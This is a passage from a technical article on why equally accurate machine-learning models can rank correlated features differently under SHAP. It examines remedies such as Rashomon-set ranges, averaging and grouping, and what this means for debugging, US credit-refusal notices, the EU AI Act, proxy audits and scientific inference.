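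A lender could instead deploy the averaged model F, which would make the signed average faithful to the model in use. F's squared error is also never higher than the average of its members' errors. Model C, for example, has an error of 1.00, while A and B each have 1.02. But every prediction would require running M models. The impossibility theorem also applies to averaged models, because a new batch of training runs can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied features.

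### The range over all good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a range instead of an average. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, they shuffle the feature's values among the cases, which breaks its connection with the outcome, and record how much the error rises. The range, called model class reliance, runs from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in the Rashomon set.

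Among the models a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2, with a correlation of 0.99 and the earlier margin of 0.05, shuffling x1 does not change the error of model B, but it raises the error by 2 in model C, by about 8 in model A, and by 13.2 in the model with the largest permitted a. The range for x1 is therefore 0 to 13.2, and x2 has the same range. The zero shows that some good model does not use x1. A lower end well above zero would show that every good model relies on the feature, which no single model or average can establish.

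These ranges can be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, took 500 bootstrap resamples of a simulated data set of 124 cases, drawing 124 cases with replacement each time. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to over ten thousand across resamples. For one feature, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, suggesting that a good model can ignore it, and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, suggesting that every good model depends on it.

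Their alternative keeps the whole distribution of importance and averages it over resamples:

1. Draw B bootstrap resamples of the data.
2. Find every model in the Rashomon set of each resample.
3. Compute the importance of feature j in each of these models.
4. For each resample, record the share of models in which this importance is at most k.
5. Average the shares over the resamples, and repeat for every value of k.

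Suppose the first resample has ten good models, four of which ignore the feature, and the second has 1,000, of which 900 ignore it. Averaging the two shares gives (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. Pooling all the models would give about 0.90, because nearly all of them come from the second resample. From the full distribution, an analyst can find a feature's average importance or the interval that contains the middle half of its importance values.

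Donnelly and colleagues also calculate how many resamples are enough. For one feature and one value of k, the estimated share is within t of its limit with probability 1 − δ if

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95 per cent probability requires 738 resamples. This bound covers only the error from using a finite number of resamples. The result also approaches a feature's true importance if models whose losses resemble those of the true process also resemble it in importance. This condition provably holds for linear models when the true process is linear and the data are unlimited.

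The method accounts for chance in the data, which an average over seeds does not. In simulations, it recovered rankings that other methods missed. In a study of people with HIV, it identified a gene, LINC00486, that nobody had studied in connection with the virus. Rudin and colleagues note that it works with almost any measure of importance. Its main limitation is that the second step is feasible only for model classes whose Rashomon sets a program can enumerate or represent, such as small decision trees. A lender with a boosted model of several hundred trees cannot use it directly.

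### Leaving close pairs unranked

A partial order ranks feature j above feature k only if every good model does, and leaves all other pairs unranked. According to Caraker and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues observed in 2023 that agreement among good models naturally produces partial orders. The resulting order is always consistent, because if every model puts income above debt and debt above age, every model also puts income above age.

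If all models must agree, one unusual model can rule out a comparison, so an analyst may prefer to require, say, 95 per cent agreement. But two comparisons can then meet the requirement while the one they imply does not. If 95 per cent of models put income above debt and 95 per cent put debt above age, as few as 90 per cent may put income above age. Even unanimity among 25 independent models leaves open the possibility that as many as 11 per cent of all possible models disagree.

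Leaving the order of two features undecided whenever their confidence intervals overlap is usually too cautious. If the two average attributions have the same standard error and vary independently, their 95 per cent intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the averages exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but a direct test of the difference at the 5 per cent level requires a gap of only 2.8.

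For collinear features, however, the rule works well. When x1's attribution is higher in one model, x2's is lower, so the gap between them varies more across models than it would for independent features. If the two attributions always have the same sum, a direct test also requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, and both methods leave the same pairs undecided.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

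As in the example of neighbouring pixels, models A, B and C agree on the total for x1 and x2 at x1 = x2 = 1. More generally, the pair's total in the model a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 is

(x1 + x2) + (a − 1) · (x1 − x2).

Only the second term depends on the model, and it is small when the features are nearly equal. For the person at (1.1, 0.9), the pair's attribution is 2.2 under A and 1.8 under B. The attributions for x1 alone are much further apart, at 2.2 under A and 0 under B.

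To find a group's total attribution, the analyst must add the signed values for each person before taking absolute values. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total DASH attribution, but their DASH averages absolute values, so this is the same as adding the bars of a global chart. For the model 2.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, the bars are 2.0 and 0.4, for a total of 2.4. But the two effects partly cancel in each person, and the mean absolute value of the pair's signed total is 1.6, the same as for A, B and C.

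A program can also treat the group as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so that x1 and x2 are always present or absent together. Marginal SHAP then takes both values from the same person and never combines x1 = 1 with x2 = −1. This removes the unrealistic inputs on which A and B differ most. For a linear model, the group's value equals the sum of the separate values for x1 and x2.

Grouping loses detail. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with a correlation above 0.5. In the LendingClub data, this would merge age with length of credit history, although the order of those two never changed. Merging income with a postcode would hide what an auditor needs to know.

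### Costs and cheaper checks

In the boosting experiments, one run of DASH took 140 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for picking and explaining the best of 30 models. For a large neural network, training even 25 copies may be infeasible. Caraker and colleagues therefore propose starting with five models and increasing the number to ten and then 25 only if some pairs remain unclear. They expect this to take about 12 models on average, based on a survey of 37 data sets.

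They also offer a check that needs only one boosted model. For each feature, it counts the share p of the T trees that split on it, and for each pair it computes

Z = |p(j) − p(k)| / √{[p(j)·(1 − p(j)) + p(k)·(1 − p(k))] / T}.

The check flags a pair of features as suspect when Z is below 1.96. For example, if 40 of 100 trees use one feature and 52 use the other, Z is 1.7, so the check flags the pair.

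On the breast-cancer data, the check flagged 49 pairs, of which 46 were unstable, but it missed 73 per cent of the unstable pairs. On two data sets with many features, between a third and a half of its warnings were false. The check misses unstable pairs because a boosted model that behaves like A makes nearly all its splits on x1, so Z is large and the pair looks stable, even though the next run may return B. Caraker and colleagues advise treating SHAP values from a single model as reliable if the check flags nothing, but this is unsafe when the check misses so many unstable pairs.

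Their second check is to train at least five models, divide the average gap between two features by its standard error, and call the pair unstable if the result is below 1.96. With only five models, the correct threshold is 2.78, and about 12 per cent of truly tied pairs would pass at 1.96.

Passing this test also means less than Caraker and colleagues claim. The test shows which feature leads on average. Its value is √M·Δ/σ, so with 25 models a value of 1.96 corresponds to Δ/σ = 0.39, and 35 per cent of single models would still reverse the pair. Caraker and colleagues state that the flip rate is at most about 2.5 per cent for a pair with a value above 1.96. To conclude that fewer than 5 per cent of single models reverse the order, an analyst with 25 models needs a value above 8.2.

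A third tool, the Feature Stability Index, divides the typical spread of a feature's SHAP values across models by its overall importance. For x1 in models A and B, the index is 1. Caraker and colleagues plot the index against importance and call features "robust drivers" if they are above the median in importance and below it in instability. On the breast-cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area are both robust drivers, with index values of about 0.9 to 1.0, though their order reverses in nearly half of all comparisons. Half the features in any data set fall below the median instability, so the label doesn't establish that a ranking is safe.

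Caraker and colleagues prove that any method that distinguishes a tie between two features from a gap of Δ, with an error rate of at most one third, must train at least σ²/(8Δ²) models. This minimum grows as the gap shrinks, so no fixed number of models is enough for every pair. For perimeter and area the minimum is only six models, but Caraker and colleagues' test would need about 250.

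## Which requirements different uses need

When equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, anyone who uses the ranking has to give up some requirement. Which one they can give up depends on what they want to know.

| Use | Needs | Can give up |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a deployed model | Faithfulness to that model | Stability, and often decisiveness |
| Giving reasons for a credit refusal | Faithfulness to the model that decided, and a definite list of reasons | Stability |
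| Auditing one model | Faithfulness to that model, and a verdict | Stability |
| Auditing a training procedure | A verdict that survives retraining | Faithfulness to any single model |
| Learning about the world | Stability, and faithfulness to the data | Faithfulness to any single model, and decisiveness |

### Debugging a deployed model

A developer who wants to know why a deployed network misclassified a melanoma as a mole needs an explanation of that network. The explanation doesn't have to hold for a retrained network. Ties do little harm, because the developer can change each tied feature in turn and rerun the model.

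Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, accepts explanations specific to one trained model for debugging in the narrow sense of checking that the model behaves as its mathematics implies. But developers also use explanations to plan the next model, for example to decide which data to collect. Hancox-Li argues that explanations used for this purpose should reflect patterns in the world. Model A's SHAP values of (2, 0) make x1 look indispensable. If the supplier of x1 doubled its price, a developer who had seen only those values might pay the higher price, even though a model trained on x2 alone has the same error.

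### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can request them. The rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* (the CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency) requires a specific statement that indicates the "principal reason(s)". The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

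- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

A notice therefore has to be faithful to the model that made the decision and decisive about which factors it lists. It doesn't have to be decisive about their order, because a notice that names both income and debt stays the same if they swap first and second place.

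The interpretation doesn't mention SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, and it doesn't require any one method of choosing reasons. It describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but they use different averages. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for each factor:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants at or just above the pass mark |
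|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 50 (30 higher) | 35 (15 higher) |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 25 | 45 (20 higher) | 45 (20 higher) |

For the same model and applicant, income is the leading reason under the first average and debt is the leading reason under the second. For a scorecard like this, the shortfalls equal the marginal SHAP values with the sign removed, and the two averages correspond to two background samples. Conditional SHAP is less suitable for notices because it can attribute part of the score to a factor that the model never scored. The interpretation also accepts other methods that produce "substantially similar" results. How that applies to a boosted model is unclear, because a model with interactions has no separate score for each factor.

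### When a retrained model gives another reason

Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio have an absolute correlation of about 0.85. SHAP ranks income first with one seed, so the notice cites insufficient income, but ranks the ratio first with another, so the notice cites excessive debt. They call this a compliance risk and recommend averaging over 25 models (DASH) so that the notice can name both factors.

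Suppose that model A scores applicants only on income and model B only on the ratio of debt payments to income. An applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $2,000 a month on her debts, a ratio of 50 per cent, and a lender using either model would refuse her. The sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has separate boxes for insufficient income and for excessive obligations in relation to income. The appendix says that ticking the closest box isn't enough if the lender used a different factor.

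If the lender used A to make the decision, B's different reason doesn't make A's notice wrong, because the rule concerns the factors that the lender scored. The joint notice would be wrong, since A doesn't use the ratio. It could also lead the applicant to spend money paying off a loan that costs her $500 a month, which would cut her ratio to 37.5 per cent but help her only under B. Averaged reasons are safe only if the averaged model also makes the decisions, or if the deployed model relies on both factors.

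A notice can still be wrong if the lender retrains the model before explaining the refusal. The lender may at first tell the applicant only that she can request the reasons. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to reply. If B replaces A in the meantime and the lender runs SHAP on B, the reply will include a factor that played no part in the refusal. The lender should save the reasons when it makes the decision, or keep the old model for at least 90 days.

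It is hard to say how often reasons would change, because the reported rates vary widely. Caraker and colleagues write that income and the ratio can swap places about half the time, but in their own simulated credit data the pair had a flip rate of only 8 per cent, at a correlation of 0.99. In another example, 20 per cent of reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none between 0.5 and 0.7, and 28 per cent at 0.9. Yet in their simulation with five kinds of income, also at a correlation of 0.7, the top reason varied for 43 per cent of refused applicants and the top two for 72 per cent.

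The most common swap in that simulation was between salary and bonus. Reporting both as "income" would make the notice more stable, but that label may be too vague. Under Appendix C, lenders that treat bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately, and the same reasoning could apply to salary and bonus.

Hancox-Li objects that even an accurate notice can mislead, because people tend to read the reason for a refusal as a justification of it. An applicant who hears one reason also doesn't learn that a hundred equally good models might have led to different reasons. This is a good argument for telling her more, but it doesn't change which factors the notice must name. Telling her more may not win her trust, though. Hancox-Li cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people who could explore several explanations of a model mostly distrusted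 the tool.

A 2022 CFPB circular covered refusals based on complex algorithms. A second, according to the CFPB, said that lenders using AI could not rely on checklist reasons that failed to identify the principal reasons specifically and accurately. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. They matter little here because the regulation and its official interpretation contain the same requirement.

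### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency rules for high-risk systems, which according to Caraker and colleagues include credit scoring. They quote it as requiring a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also document any known or predictable circumstances that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The quoted passages do not prescribe SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM or any other method. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

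Caraker and colleagues argue that providers who rely on SHAP rankings from a single model fail the first requirement when features are correlated. They add that any correlation above zero potentially puts a provider in breach unless it discloses the instability. They acknowledge that no regulator has reviewed this reading. The reading goes too far, because nearly every data set contains some correlation, and their own test on LendingClub loans found no unstable pairs. A bank that uses model A can also interpret A's output correctly from A's own SHAP values. The case for disclosure is stronger if the provider retrains regularly, because the bank will see the reasons change from one version to the next.

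### Auditing for a stand-in

An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Suppose she computes SHAP values for one model and flags it if postcode ranks above income. Caraker and colleagues' audit theorem covers two collinear features whose average importances differ by less than z·σ/√M. Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap between models, M is the number of models audited, and z is a cut-off for statistical significance. For a single model, they conclude that

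P(flag) = ½ ± ε,

where ε allows for attributions that are not normally distributed. Two independent audits would then disagree half the time.

The conclusion doesn't follow from that condition. With M = 1 and the usual cut-offs of 1.645 or 1.96, the condition allows a gap of 1.6σ. If postcode is the more important feature on average and the gap is normally distributed, the results are:

| Average gap | Audits that flag postcode | Pairs of audits that disagree |
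|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 43% |
| 1σ | 84% | 27% |
| 1.6σ | 95% | 10% |

Only the first row has a probability of about 50%. The error term doesn't support the claim either, because the paper's bound on it is 0.4748 times a ratio that is never below 1, which allows almost any probability. It also isn't safe to assume that two features have nearly equal effects. Caraker and colleagues suggest a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between postcode and income bracket, and in their simulations at 0.7, two features with effects of 1.1 and 0.9 never changed places.

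They also consider K protected traits, each with its own stand-in, and put the chance of judging all of them correctly at (½)^K, or 12.5 per cent for three. This assumes that the verdicts are independent and that the same verdict is correct for every model. The second assumption is the main problem with the theorem, because an auditor is right to flag a model that uses postcode and clear one that doesn't. The findings of an audit of a single deployed model therefore don't need to hold after retraining.

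An audit of the training procedure needs many retrained models, for instance when a regulator approves a program that the lender will rerun every month. The auditor can then estimate how often training produces a model that relies on postcode. If 13 of 25 retrained models do, the true share is probably between a third and 70 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below 5 per cent, the auditor would need 59 retrained models and find that none relied on postcode.

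In either kind of audit, the auditor should measure how much a model relies on postcode instead of checking whether postcode ranks first. A model with weights of 1.1 for income and 0.9 for postcode passes the ranking test, and one with the weights swapped fails, although both rely heavily on postcode.

A lender could also retrain until it gets a model that passes. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard, because an organisation can pick whichever good model has the most acceptable explanation. Even if the chosen model ignores postcode, that may change little for applicants. If postcode and income are very strongly correlated, a model that uses only income makes nearly the same decisions as one that uses only postcode. An auditor can check whether a model harms a group by comparing refusal rates, which requires no attributions.

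US law has recently moved away from that comparison. In April 2026, a final rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, or liability for unequal effects without intent (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus their compliance with the Act on intentional discrimination and proxies, but notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association sued over the changes in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

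### Learning about the world

A biologist who uses SHAP to choose genes for an experiment wants to learn about a disease rather than about the model. She can accept a tie between two genes, but not a list that changes with the random seed. Hancox-Li argues that robustness matters to the extent that people want to find real patterns, and calls an explanation robust if several methods that are at least partly independent lead to it. If three independent methods are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, all three are wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time.

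Retrained models are much less independent than that, because they share their data and their training program. Hancox-Li leaves open whether equally good models count as even partly independent. Without random sampling, XGBoost gives the same ranking for every seed, even where a new sample of the data would change it. Agreement across seeds is therefore weak evidence about the world, and agreement across new samples and different kinds of model is better.

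A perfectly stable ranking can still be wrong about the data, as when a penalty on x2 makes every run return model A. A ranking that matches the data may reflect correlation without causation. Hancox-Li still considers such patterns useful as hypotheses to test by other methods.

For collinear features, the best test is an experiment that changes one feature without the other. Caraker and colleagues calculate how many observations are needed to establish which of two features has the larger effect. The number is proportional to 1/(1 − r)², where r is the correlation that remains during the experiment. Suppose the effects are 1.1 and 0.9, the noise has a variance of 1, and each trial raises one feature by one standard deviation. If the other feature doesn't change (r = 0), about 155 observations give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the right order, with a 5 per cent risk of a false result.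 If r is 0.9, the experiment needs about 15,500.
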